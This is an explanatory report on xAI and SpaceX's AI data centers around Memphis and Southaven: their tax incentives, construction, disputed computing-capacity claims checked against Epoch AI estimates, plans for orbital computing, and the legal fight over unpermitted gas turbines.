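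Forecasts for the program differ. The City of Memphis said the neighborhoods' share could exceed $100 million over a decade, while the Tri-State Defender gives $100 million as the city's total revenue, of which the neighborhoods would get a quarter, or $25 million. The city's forecast would require xAI's tax bill to average about three times its first-year level.

In November 2026 Memphis was ahead of its budget, partly because of tax revenue from SpaceX, but its chief financial officer warned that this wasn't yet a trend, according to The Daily Memphian's *SpaceX tax revenue helps keep Memphis ahead of budget*. The county's new assessor, Javier Bailey, is working with other assessors on legislation that would change how Tennessee taxes data centers.

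### Are the incentives worth it?

Mississippi's development agency argues that the tax breaks cost nothing if the company would otherwise have gone elsewhere, because the state would never have collected the taxes. Thirty-eight states offer direct incentives to data centers, and the agency calls them an "entry fee" for a competition it can't avoid. Even a reduced property tax can raise a lot of money for a small local government. Amazon will pay Madison County, Mississippi, an estimated $28 million in 2027 under a similar agreement, according to Lin.

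Kasia Tarczynska of Good Jobs First, a group that studies business subsidies, told Lin that governments often subsidize projects that would have gone ahead anyway. Georgia's state auditors estimated that 70 percent of the state's data centers would have come without its tax exemption, which cost the state $474 million in the 2025 fiscal year. They also credited the exemption with adding more than $1.2 billion in value to the economy, but that value is not tax revenue, so the two figures don't show that the state gained more revenue than it gave up.

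xAI looks like one of the companies that would have come anyway. It had built two data centers in Memphis without a formal tax break. By mid-2025 it had bought a power plant in Southaven to supply the second, and Mississippi had let it run gas turbines there for up to a year without a permit. A warehouse close to that plant was an obvious choice for the next site. The incentives may still have affected which side of the border got new buildings, since xAI could use the same power on either side. That would make them worth something to Southaven, but it would be a poor use of state money if the only other candidate was a few miles away.

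The public can't easily check the deal in Southaven. Lin found that Madison County was the only county in Mississippi that published its expected payments and tied the size of the fee to jobs and investment. DeSoto County could do the same. The state program has annual reviews, and a company that breaks the rules can lose its exemptions, but the program requires only 20 jobs.

The Shelby County assessor's office found that data centers had not affected home values or rents in Memphis, according to The Daily Memphian's *Data centers had little impact on Memphis home prices, assessor reports*.

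### The buildings added in 2026

In March 2026 the company applied to build a four-story, $659 million building, according to ServerNews' *SpaceX/xAI построит четвёртый ЦОД в Мемфисе и избавится от «нелегальных» газовых турбин* (2026). This is probably Minihard, the fourth data center, which Musk confirmed in July. Minihard stands beside the first Colossus 2 building in Memphis. Its name, like MACROHARDRR, is a joke about Microsoft.

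The next two sites, Gun Range and Spam, are both in Southaven. Gun Range was a training ground for the city's police and firefighters. Southaven gave MZX Tech the 51-acre property in exchange for 69 acres elsewhere and $40 million for new city buildings. On 1 September 2026 the city approved plans for a data center of about 660,000 square feet there. Charlie Hoots, the only alderman to vote against the design, told Strebig that "a lot of stuff is going on and nothing is finished". City zoning treats data storage as a kind of warehouse, which leaves officials with little control over such projects. The Spam site is a converted warehouse that used to store Spam, the canned meat.

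| Site | City and state | Earlier use | Opening date or latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | Memphis, Tennessee | Electrolux factory | Opened September 2024 |
| Colossus 2, first building | Memphis, Tennessee | Warehouse | Opened January 2026 |
| MACROHARDRR | Southaven, Mississippi | Warehouse | Under construction in September 2026 |
| Minihard | Memphis, Tennessee | New building | Under construction in September 2026 |
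| Gun Range | Southaven, Mississippi | Police and fire training ground | Planned for late November 2026 |
| Spam | Southaven, Mississippi | Food warehouse | Planned for December 2026 |

Harress reported that Musk gave the target dates for Gun Range and Spam in a post on X after walking around the campus at midnight. Musk assigned Gun Range to training and Spam to inference.

Minihard and Gun Range are the best evidence that the company can build fast without an existing shell. Knuhtsen and colleagues put construction at about five months for Minihard and expected about four for Gun Range. These times don't include planning or filling the buildings with working GPUs, but they are still much shorter than two years. They suggest that parallel work and a willingness to spend explain more of the speed than the old buildings do.

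Some of the speed may also have come from starting work too early. Mississippi's environmental regulator alleged that MZX Tech began earthwork and construction at three sites before it was covered by the state's stormwater permit, which limits the mud and pollution in rain runoff from building sites. According to *SpaceX AI in talks with Mississippi regulators over data center issues* (Udinmwen, 2026), the state sought up to $25,000 for each day of violation, about $6.1 million in total, and the company wanted to settle the allegations together. At the maximum rate, that total represents 244 days of violations across the three sites. The AI segment spent more than $6.1 million an hour on buildings and equipment in the third quarter, so the penalty gives the company little reason to wait for a permit.

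### Beyond the Memphis area

By July 2026 the company was preparing for at least one large data center in Texas, according to Chen (2026) in *SpaceXAI reportedly eyes Texas expansion in broader AI infrastructure push*. In November Knuhtsen and colleagues identified a site at Starbase, SpaceX's rocket base in southern Texas. They also expected a data center at TeraFab, a chip factory that Musk plans in Grimes County. The Starbase project would reuse land and facilities from the rocket business, as xAI had reused factories and warehouses.

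Musk has also proposed a $50 billion AI campus near the small town of Willcox, Arizona, which would cost two and a half times the sum that Mississippi announced in January. Migoya (2026) reported in *Elon Musk reveals name for massive AI data center in southeast Arizona* that the project faces questions about power, water and its effect on the community ahead of a hearing on 9 December.

"Tennessee data centers" was a fair description of the sites xAI was running when it announced the Series E, but even then it described the expansion poorly. Of the four sites added after the first Colossus 2 building, only Minihard is in Tennessee. If Musk's planned chip counts hold, slightly more than half of the GPUs at Colossus 2 will be in Mississippi. "Memphis-area" fits the six sites built or under way there, but it won't cover all of the company's data centers if the projects in Texas and Arizona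 go ahead.

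## How large the computing capacity is

By late November 2026, Colossus 2 was probably the largest AI data center in the world. When xAI announced the Series E in January, the site was much smaller than the company's statements implied. Companies measure capacity in chips, H100 equivalents or watts, and any of these can make a site look bigger than it is.

### Chips, H100 equivalents and watts

A chip count doesn't distinguish old chips from new ones, and product names can make the count itself ambiguous. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 GPUs, so "50,000 GB200s" could mean 50,000 GPUs or 100,000. Industry sources usually mean 50,000 GPUs, according to the *Methodology* of Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of AI data centers from public evidence.

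H100 equivalents adjust for a chip's generation by comparing maximum speeds, but memory and networking also affect how much work a chip gets done. Nvidia's H200 has more memory than the H100, which helps models answer users faster, but it counts as one H100 because its arithmetic is no faster. The count also depends on the type of arithmetic. Epoch AI uses the speed for 8-bit numbers, which it believes most leading companies use for training. Nvidia's newer chips are at least twice as fast with 4-bit numbers, but the H100 is not, so a company can double its newer chips' H100 equivalents by using the 4-bit speed instead.

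A data center's power in watts depends on which equipment is counted. Epoch AI distinguishes the GPUs alone, the servers that hold them, all the IT equipment including network switches, and the whole facility with its cooling and electrical losses. Watts also don't measure computing capacity. In early November 2026, Amazon's data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, had more IT power than Colossus 2 but about 26 percent less computing capacity, because it uses Amazon's own Trainium chips.

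### A worked example

The first cluster at Colossus 2 had about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 megawatts of "compute power", according to SpaceX. Nvidia advertises 3.958 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second for an H100 and 10 quadrillion for each GPU in a GB200 server. Both figures assume that the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zeros. Training rarely works that way, so Epoch halves them, to 1.979 and 5 quadrillion. Each GB200 GPU is therefore worth about 2.53 H100s:

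110,000 × (5 ÷ 1.979) ≈ 278,000 H100 equivalents

For the power, 210 megawatts divided by 110,000 is about 1.91 kilowatts for each GPU and its share of the server. Epoch adds 14 percent for the switches and other IT equipment outside the servers:

110,000 × 1.91 kilowatts × 1.14 ≈ 239 megawatts of IT power

The whole facility needs more than 239 megawatts. For a company like xAI, Epoch usually multiplies by 1.4 to estimate peak power, which gives about 335 megawatts. A company could truthfully describe this one cluster as 210, 239 or 335 megawatts.

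The first cluster at Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100s and 130 megawatts of power, or 1.3 kilowatts per H100. The GB200 cluster needs about 0.76 kilowatts to do the same amount of computing as one H100, so it does about 70 percent more computing per watt.

### Testing the January claims

xAI said it had ended 2025 with more than a million H100 equivalents at its two sites. Epoch's estimates add up to little more than half of that. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* lists 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 B200s, which come to 276,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the second site at 278,000 in both October 2025 and mid-January 2026. The total is 554,000.

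Either of two more generous assumptions would still leave the total below the claimed million. SpaceX's prospectus describes a second cluster at Colossus 2, with 110,000 GB300 processors. If xAI had installed all of them by New Year's Eve, the total would have been about 832,000. Counting only Epoch's chips, but at their 4-bit speed, gives about 907,000. xAI could have passed a million by combining the two assumptions, or by counting chips it had received but not yet switched on. By Epoch's measure, the two sites passed a million between early April and mid-June 2026.

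xAI also called Colossus 1 and 2 the world's largest AI supercomputers. Epoch AI's record of the largest sites puts New Carlisle first at the end of 2025, with about 470,000 H100 equivalents. In January, Meta's Prometheus in Ohio and a Microsoft site in Atlanta were also larger than either Colossus. xAI's sites come first only if the two count as one.

Musk then announced in January that Colossus 2 had reached a gigawatt. Epoch replied that the site had only about 350 megawatts of cooling, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Epoch said this was too little to run 550,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs (the generation that includes the GB200 and GB300) at full power, even in winter. It expected the site to reach a gigawatt in May. Komersant's *Musk's company is the first in the world* nevertheless credited Epoch's analysts with finding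 that xAI had passed a gigawatt.

Musk's "almost 2 gigawatts" was the capacity planned for the sites once MACROHARDRR was running. SpaceX's June prospectus lists about 1.0 gigawatt for Colossus 1 and 2 together, roughly half of Musk's figure. SpaceX had 1.7 gigawatts on 30 September, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026), and expected to pass 2 gigawatts by the end of the year, about a year after Musk announced his figure.

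### Installed, powered and planned capacity

SpaceX's official measure of computing capacity is "Nameplate Compute Draw", the number of GPUs installed in its data centers multiplied by the power each one needs. It excludes cooling power and electrical losses, and includes installed GPUs even if the site doesn't yet have the electricity or cooling to run them.

Epoch tries to estimate powered capacity, which is how much a site could run at once. The table shows the sum of Epoch's figures for Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 beside SpaceX's figures. SpaceX's June figure comes from Fortune's *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors* (2026).

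| Date | Installed, company figure | IT power, outside estimate | H100 equivalents, outside estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-January 2026 | — | 579 MW | 554,000 |
| End of March to early April 2026 | 1.0 GW | 830 MW | 832,000 |
| June 2026 | 1.4 GW | 1,286 MW | 1,388,000 |
| End of September 2026 | 1.7 GW | — | — |
| Late November 2026 | — | 1,586 MW | 1,751,000 |

Some of the difference in March may come from GPUs that were not running yet. The prospectus describes two working clusters at Colossus 2, with 430 megawatts between them, and Colossus 1 had a little over 300. That leaves more than 250 megawatts of the reported gigawatt unaccounted for. SpaceX was then preparing another 220,000 GB300s at Colossus 2 and may already have installed some of them. But the company's figure was also higher than Epoch's before Colossus 2 opened. Bavto (2026) gives 400 megawatts for the second quarter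 of 2025, when Epoch's estimate for Colossus 1 was 278. SpaceX may assign more power to each chip than Epoch does.

SpaceX claims to have built the first "gigawatt-scale" training cluster. The prospectus applies that term to anything designed to generate, transmit or consume approximately a gigawatt or more, so a site can qualify by its design before it has the chips.

Even a fully powered site rarely uses all its capacity. Average consumption across the data centers that Epoch AI tracks is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity because of maintenance and idle time.

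### How Epoch AI makes its estimates

Epoch starts with satellite images, which show when crews clear land, finish roofs and install equipment. AI chips produce so much heat that most large sites have rows of cooling units outside the building. Analysts identify the type of unit, count the units and their fans, and use the specifications of hundreds of similar products to estimate how much heat each unit can remove. They multiply that estimate by the number of units, then divide by an allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies to get the IT power.

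Epoch also uses permits. Air quality permits usually list the generators or turbines at a site, and the applications can include blueprints. If a company discloses how many chips it has, Epoch prefers to calculate the power from that number, because this is more reliable than counting fans.

Epoch AI says that about 80 percent of its IT power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the type of cooling can cause larger errors. Epoch once mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

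Epoch's best-known figure for Colossus 2, which it used from June 2026 until November, is 946 megawatts of IT power. The estimate relies on figures in SpaceX's prospectus, which gives 210 and 220 megawatts for the first two clusters and "over 400" for the third phase. These add up to 830, and multiplying by 1.14 gives 946. Epoch used images to help decide whether the third phase was in place. Analysts found enough cooling for about 850 megawatts and enough generating capacity for about 900, and concluded that it was in place. The same kind of check had contradicted Musk in January, so it does test the company's claims, but it couldn't show whether every GPU was there.

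### Colossus 2 and its rivals

In its ranking of 6 November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, Epoch put New Carlisle first with 1,037 megawatts and Colossus 2 second with 946. By 23 November it had raised Colossus 2 to 1,246. These are the five largest sites on that date:

| Data center | Chip owner and main user | H100 equivalents | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
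| Colossus 2 | SpaceX, with several users | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 770,000 | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 MW |

Colossus 2 has about 45 percent more computing capacity than Abilene. It would still lead if the estimates were slightly wrong, but if its capacity were overestimated by a factor of 1.4, the lead would almost disappear. Abilene is also growing quickly. Its estimated capacity in Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* doubled from 509,000 to 1,019,000 H100 equivalents between 28 October and 1 November, though part of the increase came from Epoch revising its earlier estimate.

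SpaceX has the largest data center, but Google had more total computing power in Epoch AI's June data. Google's sites added up to roughly 1.8 million H100 equivalents, compared with 1.4 million for SpaceX's two. Google spreads its chips over many sites, none of which is in the top five. The largest, in Pryor, Oklahoma, had about 310,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch estimates that its database covers only 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, so Google's real total is probably higher.

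Chinese sites are far smaller. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had about 81,000 H100 equivalents in early November. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put this at 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity, though it is between 5 and 6 percent under the later estimate for Colossus 2. Epoch's June data included a larger Chinese site, Alibaba's in Zhangbei, with about 130,000 H100 equivalents.

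The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, and its holder has changed often. In its early November ranking, Epoch expected four other sites to be larger than Colossus 2 by 2028, the largest being Microsoft's in Wisconsin with almost 2.3 gigawatts of IT power. Epoch forecast 1.5 gigawatts for Colossus 2 in 2027, much less than SpaceX plans.

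### Ten gigawatts in 2027?

On SpaceX's first earnings call, in August 2026, Musk said the company might have "closer to 10 gigawatts" of computing capacity by the end of 2027, according to a transcript from Stock Alarm. He also gave a "tentative target" of 20 gigawatts of power and cooling. New Project Media's *Musk says SpaceX targeting 20 GW of AI power and cooling infrastructure* (2026) reported that he thought 15 was more likely, because about a quarter of the projects would run late. That is consistent with his computing estimate if a facility needs 1.4 times as much power as its computers, since 15 gigawatts would then support just under 11 gigawatts of computing.

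SemiAnalysis, the research firm that has followed Colossus most closely, thinks the plan is feasible. In *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026) based this view mainly on construction speed. At Minihard's pace, they wrote, SpaceX would have time to put up many more buildings of 450 to 500 megawatts before the end of 2027. They also believed SpaceX could find enough land with easy permits and access to natural gas. They expected SpaceX to pay for the plan by having Nvidia finance some of the chips and by charging customers very high prices for capacity that nobody else could deliver as quickly.

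In November Knuhtsen and colleagues reported that 3.6 gigawatts was already under construction and that SpaceX had raised its 2027 estimate to about 13 gigawatts. They compared this with all the data center capacity Google has built since 1999.

Their own figures don't account for a large part of the plan. They had identified sites for a little over 9 of the 13 gigawatts and power for a little over 8. They had given the list of suitable sites to paying subscribers, so the public can't easily check it. To go from 2 gigawatts to 10 in a year, SpaceX would also have to add an average of 2 every quarter, much faster than it has ever built. It added 0.4 gigawatts in the second quarter of 2026 and 0.3 in the third.

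Cost may be a bigger obstacle than construction. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis assume $50 billion per gigawatt, or $400 billion for 8 gigawatts. They forecast that SpaceX's total capital expenditure in 2028 will be $197 billion, enough for less than 4 gigawatts even if none of it went to rockets. They expect rents of $30 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt a year and say these would repay the investment in less than a year. But at their own cost figure, repayment would take a year at the highest rent and 20 months at the lowest, before operating costs. Epoch AI uses a lower cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, at which the whole Series E would buy about 530 megawatts.

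SpaceX also needs the chips, and its compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs, according to The Decoder. Rubin is the Nvidia generation after Blackwell, and Musk said SpaceX would build only on Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems. He expects to get "a very significant percentage" of Nvidia's GPUs in 2027, according to Fortune. He called this an "understanding" with Nvidia, which is weaker than a contract, and other large buyers will want the same chips.

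Ten gigawatts would be far more than SpaceX needs to train one model. With chips no more efficient than those at Colossus 2, it would provide about 12 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimated in November 2025 that the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million. The rest would have to go to inference, smaller experiments or paying customers.

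Based on these numbers, I think SpaceX will most likely fall well short of its 10-gigawatt target, though reaching even half of it would more than double the company's capacity in a year.

### Data centers in orbit

In its prospectus, SpaceX supports Musk's argument for data centers in orbit with figures on electricity supply. It says US generation grew by less than 3 percent a year between 2023 and 2025, after about 15 years of almost no growth, while demand from data centers rose much faster. SpaceX wants to put AI chips on solar-powered satellites, starting "as early as 2028". In a suitable orbit, the satellites would have sunlight almost all the time, with no atmosphere in the way. The company says a solar panel there can produce more than five times as much energy as one of the same size on the ground.

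The company says the satellites would suit inference, which makes sense because inference doesn't need one huge cluster. Starlink would carry the answers to users. SpaceX already builds and operates thousands of satellites, and says it has solved the hardest part by doing so.

SpaceX's long-term goal is to launch 100 gigawatts of computing capacity a year. It assumes its satellites will provide 100 kilowatts of computing per metric ton, so it would need to put a million tons into orbit annually. It launched 2,213 tons in 2025. Starship, the large reusable rocket the plan depends on, is designed to carry 100 tons, so SpaceX would need 10,000 flights a year, or 27 a day. When SpaceX filed the prospectus, Starship had made 12 test flights and had not yet begun delivering payloads to orbit.

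A first gigawatt is more plausible. It would take 10,000 tons of satellites and about 100 Starship flights, if SpaceX can build satellites that light. Cooling will make this difficult, because space has no air to carry heat away and satellites have to radiate it. A panel near room temperature radiates less than a kilowatt per square meter, counting both sides, so a gigawatt of chips would need more than a square kilometer of radiators.

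Free sunlight also saves a limited amount, because most of the cost of a data center is hardware that a satellite would need too. In Epoch's cost model, each gigawatt on the ground costs $38 billion, of which $26 billion is for servers and networking. SpaceX would also have to pay for the launch. The company hopes to reduce the cost of chips by making its own at TeraFab, but it had not settled a budget or timetable for the factory when it filed the prospectus.

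SpaceX admits many of these problems in its risk disclosures. It warns that delays to Starship would hold up the satellites, that conditions in space could make them fail, and that debris could hit them. It says its plans for orbital computing involve technologies that are unproven or "do not exist", and may never make commercial sense. It also says in the prospectus that the timeline for the 100 gigawatts a year may be "difficult or impossible to determine".

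## Electricity, cooling and the dispute over gas turbines

SpaceX's argument for computing in orbit starts from a shortage of electricity on Earth. xAI ran into that shortage in Memphis in 2024 and responded by generating its own power with natural gas turbines. It installed the turbines faster than it got permits for them, and a federal court is now considering whether that was legal.

### Why xAI did not wait for the grid

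Crews can turn a warehouse into a data center in months, but a utility often needs years to supply it with hundreds of megawatts. The utility may have to order transformers, build a substation and power lines, and find a power plant with spare capacity.

Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), the city's utility, could provide Colossus 1 with 50 megawatts from an existing substation by August 2024, according to *xAI Colossus Memphis*, an unsigned guide to the permit records and court papers. The first cluster needed 130 megawatts, not counting cooling. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal power company that supplies MLGW, did not approve another 150 megawatts until that November, when Colossus 1 was already running. xAI filled the gap with gas turbines. Satellite images from 12 June 2024 showed 16 of them, with a total capacity of 106 megawatts.

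In December 2024, the Greater Memphis Chamber announced that xAI would expand to at least a million GPUs, which implied demand of 1,000 to 1,500 megawatts. The next month, MLGW's chief executive, Doug McGowen, told the City Council that the limit on supply was "a physics problem, not a political problem".

Waiting for the grid can cost more than buying turbines. Gaffney reported in Scientific American that Cleanview, an energy data firm, estimates an AI data center can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, delaying a 200-megawatt site by a month costs at least $167 million in revenue. xAI earned far less than that in 2025, when it used its GPUs mainly for Grok, but it was competing with companies that were also adding capacity.

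xAI also agreed to build a new substation for Colossus 1, at a cost of about $24 million, and hand it over to MLGW. This was closer to a loan than a gift, because xAI would get the money back through a monthly allowance. By the end of summer 2025, Colossus 1 ran on TVA power and turbines with permits. For Colossus 2, MLGW had discussed up to 1.1 gigawatts of grid power with xAI, but as of May 2025 the company had made no final request.

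### From the turbines to the racks

A gas turbine compresses air, burns natural gas in it, and uses the hot exhaust to spin blades that drive a generator. Jet engines work in much the same way, so companies can convert old ones into generators. *AI data centres are bringing old aircraft engines back to life* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes these conversions as a way to avoid years of grid delays.

Medium-voltage lines carry electricity from the turbines in Southaven across the state border to Colossus 2. Transformers then lower the voltage, and power supplies convert the alternating current into the direct current that the GPUs need. In images of the site, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues identified the medium-voltage lines and the first Tesla Megapacks, batteries about the size of a shipping container.

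The batteries protect the turbines from sudden changes in demand. During training, all the GPUs in a cluster exchange results at the same time and use less power while they do it, so the cluster's power demand can drop and recover within seconds. If the run crashes, demand falls almost at once.

A generator has to turn at a constant speed to keep the current at 60 cycles per second. It slows down when demand jumps and speeds up when demand drops, until its controls cut the fuel. If the speed changes too much, safety equipment disconnects the generator. Many power stations on a regional grid share the effect of a change in demand, but a private plant has to absorb all of it.

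If a cluster repeatedly draws 200 megawatts for four seconds and then 120 megawatts for one second, its average demand is 184 megawatts. The turbines can run steadily at that level if batteries absorb 64 megawatts during the one-second dip and supply 16 megawatts for the other four seconds. The batteries take in only about 18 kilowatt-hours during each dip, and a single Megapack can store almost 4,000. But a Megapack can absorb or deliver only about 2 megawatts, so this cluster would need more than 30 of them.

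Batteries can also carry the load for a while if a turbine fails. SpaceX said in its prospectus that it had deployed the first gigawatt-scale Megapack installation in 2026, according to Eka's *50 interesting things for climate & health in the SpaceX S-1* (2026). The batteries store power from the turbines rather than generate it, so they don't reduce the need for gas.

### The power plant in Southaven

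In May 2025 the Greater Memphis Chamber said that xAI would put no turbines in Memphis for Colossus 2. xAI put them in Mississippi instead. In July its subsidiary MZX Tech acquired a former Duke Energy power plant on Stanton Road in Southaven. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues called this a "genius move" after the opposition xAI had met in Memphis.

The company planned a permanent 1.2-gigawatt gas plant on the site and brought in turbines on trailers to supply Colossus 2 until it had a permit. The early counts in the table come from Earthjustice's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026), a letter from environmental lawyers that draws on emails between xAI's consultant and the state regulator. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) gives the June count, and Gaffney gives the July figures.

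| Date | Temporary turbines in Southaven | Generating capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-August 2025 | 3 | about 50 MW |
| October 2025 | 18 | 354 to 400 MW |
| February 2026 | 27 | 495 MW |
| June 2026 | 57 | — |
| July 2026 | 69 | about 1,775 MW |

The public learned of the growth late. *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) bases its count on the regulator's emails, and within weeks the count had reached 69. By then the plant could power more than 1.4 million homes.

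The capacity was larger than Colossus 2 needed in July. Epoch AI estimated the site's IT power at that time at 946 megawatts, or about 1,300 megawatts at peak with cooling and losses. A plant without grid backup needs spare turbines for repairs and breakdowns, and the company was also preparing to add GPUs.

xAI rents many of its turbines. Its main supplier is Solaris Energy Infrastructure, which had about 400 megawatts in use at xAI's sites in September 2025. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues found that xAI accounted for 1,140 megawatts, or 67 percent, of Solaris's orders. About 240 megawatts of that was for Colossus 1. A joint venture, of which Solaris owns 50.1 percent and xAI 49.9 percent, was to own the other 900. Solaris expected to have more than 1.1 gigawatts of turbines running for xAI by the second quarter of 2027.

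The arrangement let xAI use turbines that Solaris already had or had ordered while paying only part of the cost. xAI later also bought turbines outright. Gizmodo reported that SpaceX's filing showed an investment of nearly $3 billion in gas turbines, about 15 percent of the Series E.

Mississippi's permit board unanimously approved the permanent 41-turbine plant on 10 March 2026. No one had spoken in support of it at a public hearing three weeks earlier.

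### The permit in Tennessee

The Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution, requires a permit before anyone builds a major stationary source of pollution. For these plants, the threshold is the potential to emit 250 tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides. The owner of a major source has to install the best available pollution controls and study the source's effect on the surrounding air. For mobile engines, such as those in bulldozers, manufacturers have to meet emission standards, but the owner doesn't need a permit at every work site. The legal dispute is about whether a turbine on a trailer should count as a stationary source or a mobile engine.

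xAI had no air permit when it installed the turbines at Colossus 1. At the peak, in the spring of 2025, it had 35 of them, with a capacity of about 420 megawatts. On 2 July 2025 the Shelby County Health Department gave an xAI affiliate a permit for 15 turbines with potential emissions of 87 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The department released a letter at the same time in which it classified all temporary turbines, whatever their size, as "nonroad engines" that need no local permit. That excused the turbines already there and would have let xAI bring in more without telling anyone.

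The NAACP, a national civil rights organization, and the Memphis group Young, Gifted & Green appealed. Their lawyers at the Southern Environmental Law Center relied on the federal definition of a nonroad engine, which excludes any engine that must meet the federal standards for new stationary sources. Those standards cover turbines that burn more than 10 million British thermal units of fuel an hour, and specifically include turbines mounted on vehicles "for portability". The smallest turbines at Colossus 1 burned 60 million an hour. If this reading is right, none of the turbines there could be nonroad engines, however briefly they stayed.

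The lawyers also argued that the 15-turbine permit was too lenient. When the department issued it, xAI was running at least 11 other turbines, which could emit 560 tons a year. That would already have made the site a major source, so the new turbines would have needed a stricter permit.

The local Air Pollution Control Board dismissed the appeal 6 to 1 in December 2025. It accepted xAI's statement that the unpermitted turbines were gone, so it did not decide whether the exemption had been legal. A month later the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a final rule under which turbines in long-term use at one site count as stationary even if they are portable. This supported the NAACP's reading, but xAI could cite older guidance from the EPA's regional office, which had treated turbines used at a site for less than 364 days as temporary.

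### Mississippi's one-year exemption

xAI used the same approach in Southaven. On 25 July 2025 it told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) that it planned to use portable turbines until it got a permit for the permanent plant, and that it believed this was allowed. MDEQ agreed four days later, on two conditions. Each turbine had to stay on its trailer, which made it "mobile", and leave within twelve months, which made it "temporary". The first ones arrived on 1 August.

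The regulator answered before learning from xAI how many turbines the company would bring or how much they might pollute. It was still worried about air quality, citing existing problems in DeSoto County, and "implored" xAI to keep emissions down.

The law center rejects the exemption entirely. "Mobile, temporary, portable, whatever you want to call them, turbines need air permits," its attorney Patrick Anderson said in a story carried by DeSoto County News. The NAACP argues that a state agency can't exempt a company from a federal requirement, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center*.

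xAI had a better excuse in Southaven than in Memphis, because this time it had asked first and had the regulator's approval in writing. But it had also just been through a year of public argument about the same legal theory. In June 2025, before it wrote to MDEQ, the NAACP had formally warned that it might sue over the turbines at Colossus 1.

### The lawsuit and the government's attempt to stop it

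The NAACP and its Mississippi branch sued xAI and MZX Tech in federal court on 14 April 2026. They accuse the companies of running 27 turbines without a permit, without the best available pollution controls, and without meeting the federal standard for formaldehyde. The Clean Air Act lets private citizens bring such cases when regulators don't. In May the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction to stop the emissions while the case continues. By then xAI had added six more turbines, according to Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*.

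In June the US Department of Justice asked to join the case as a plaintiff alongside the NAACP, and then to have it dismissed. The department argued that only the government can decide how to enforce federal law, and that shutting off power to Colossus 2 would harm national security. Mississippi's governor also wrote in support of xAI. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, told the court that Grok "provides critical support" to the military and was one of only four proprietary models capable of national security work.

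xAI went further in October, in a brief to the federal appeals court. It said that the military relied on Grok for targeting in an ongoing conflict, and that with an injunction Grok "would effectively cease to function", as reported in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). The company had made Grok more dependent on the Southaven plant by agreeing in May to rent out all of Colossus 1, which has grid power and permitted turbines. A court could also order better controls or a faster replacement of the turbines without an immediate shutdown.

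On 19 October, Judge Debra Brown ruled on the government's request, letting the EPA's administrator join the case but holding that the Clean Air Act gives the government no power to end it alone. The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026) records that the appeals court had also refused to pause the proceedings. Moltzen's *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (2026) reports that the Justice Department then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government can end the suit.

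On 30 October Judge Brown refused xAI's request to dismiss the case. She found that the NAACP had the right to sue, that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's federally approved air quality plan, and that citizen suits do not take over the president's powers. Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reported that Brown accepted that the regulator had told xAI the turbines were exempt, but said the regulator's view did not bind the court.

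That ruling removed xAI's main defense, at least in this court. The court did not decide whether the company broke the law, or whether to impose an injunction or penalties. xAI's reliance on the regulator's letter may still reduce any penalties, because judges can consider a company's good faith when setting them.

The maximum penalty is $124,426 a day for each violation. From 1 August 2025 to the ruling, that comes to about $57 million for one continuous violation, or $170 million for three. SpaceX's AI segment spent slightly more than that on an average day in the third quarter. The total could be much larger if the court counted each turbine separately, but an order to stop running the turbines would probably hurt the company more than a fine would.

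### The agreement to remove 69 turbines

Nguyen (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027* on 31 July 2026 that the company had agreed with MDEQ to remove all its temporary turbines. The first ones reached their twelve-month limit the next day. Removals were to start in August and finish by July 2027, and the NAACP continued its lawsuit, according to Begeek's *SpaceXAI promet enfin de retirer ses turbines litigieuses d’ici 2027* (2026).

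The timetable may not be much stricter than the original exemption, under which a turbine that arrived in July 2026 would have had to leave by July 2027. The neighbors benefit mainly because the dates are now in a state order that MDEQ can enforce.

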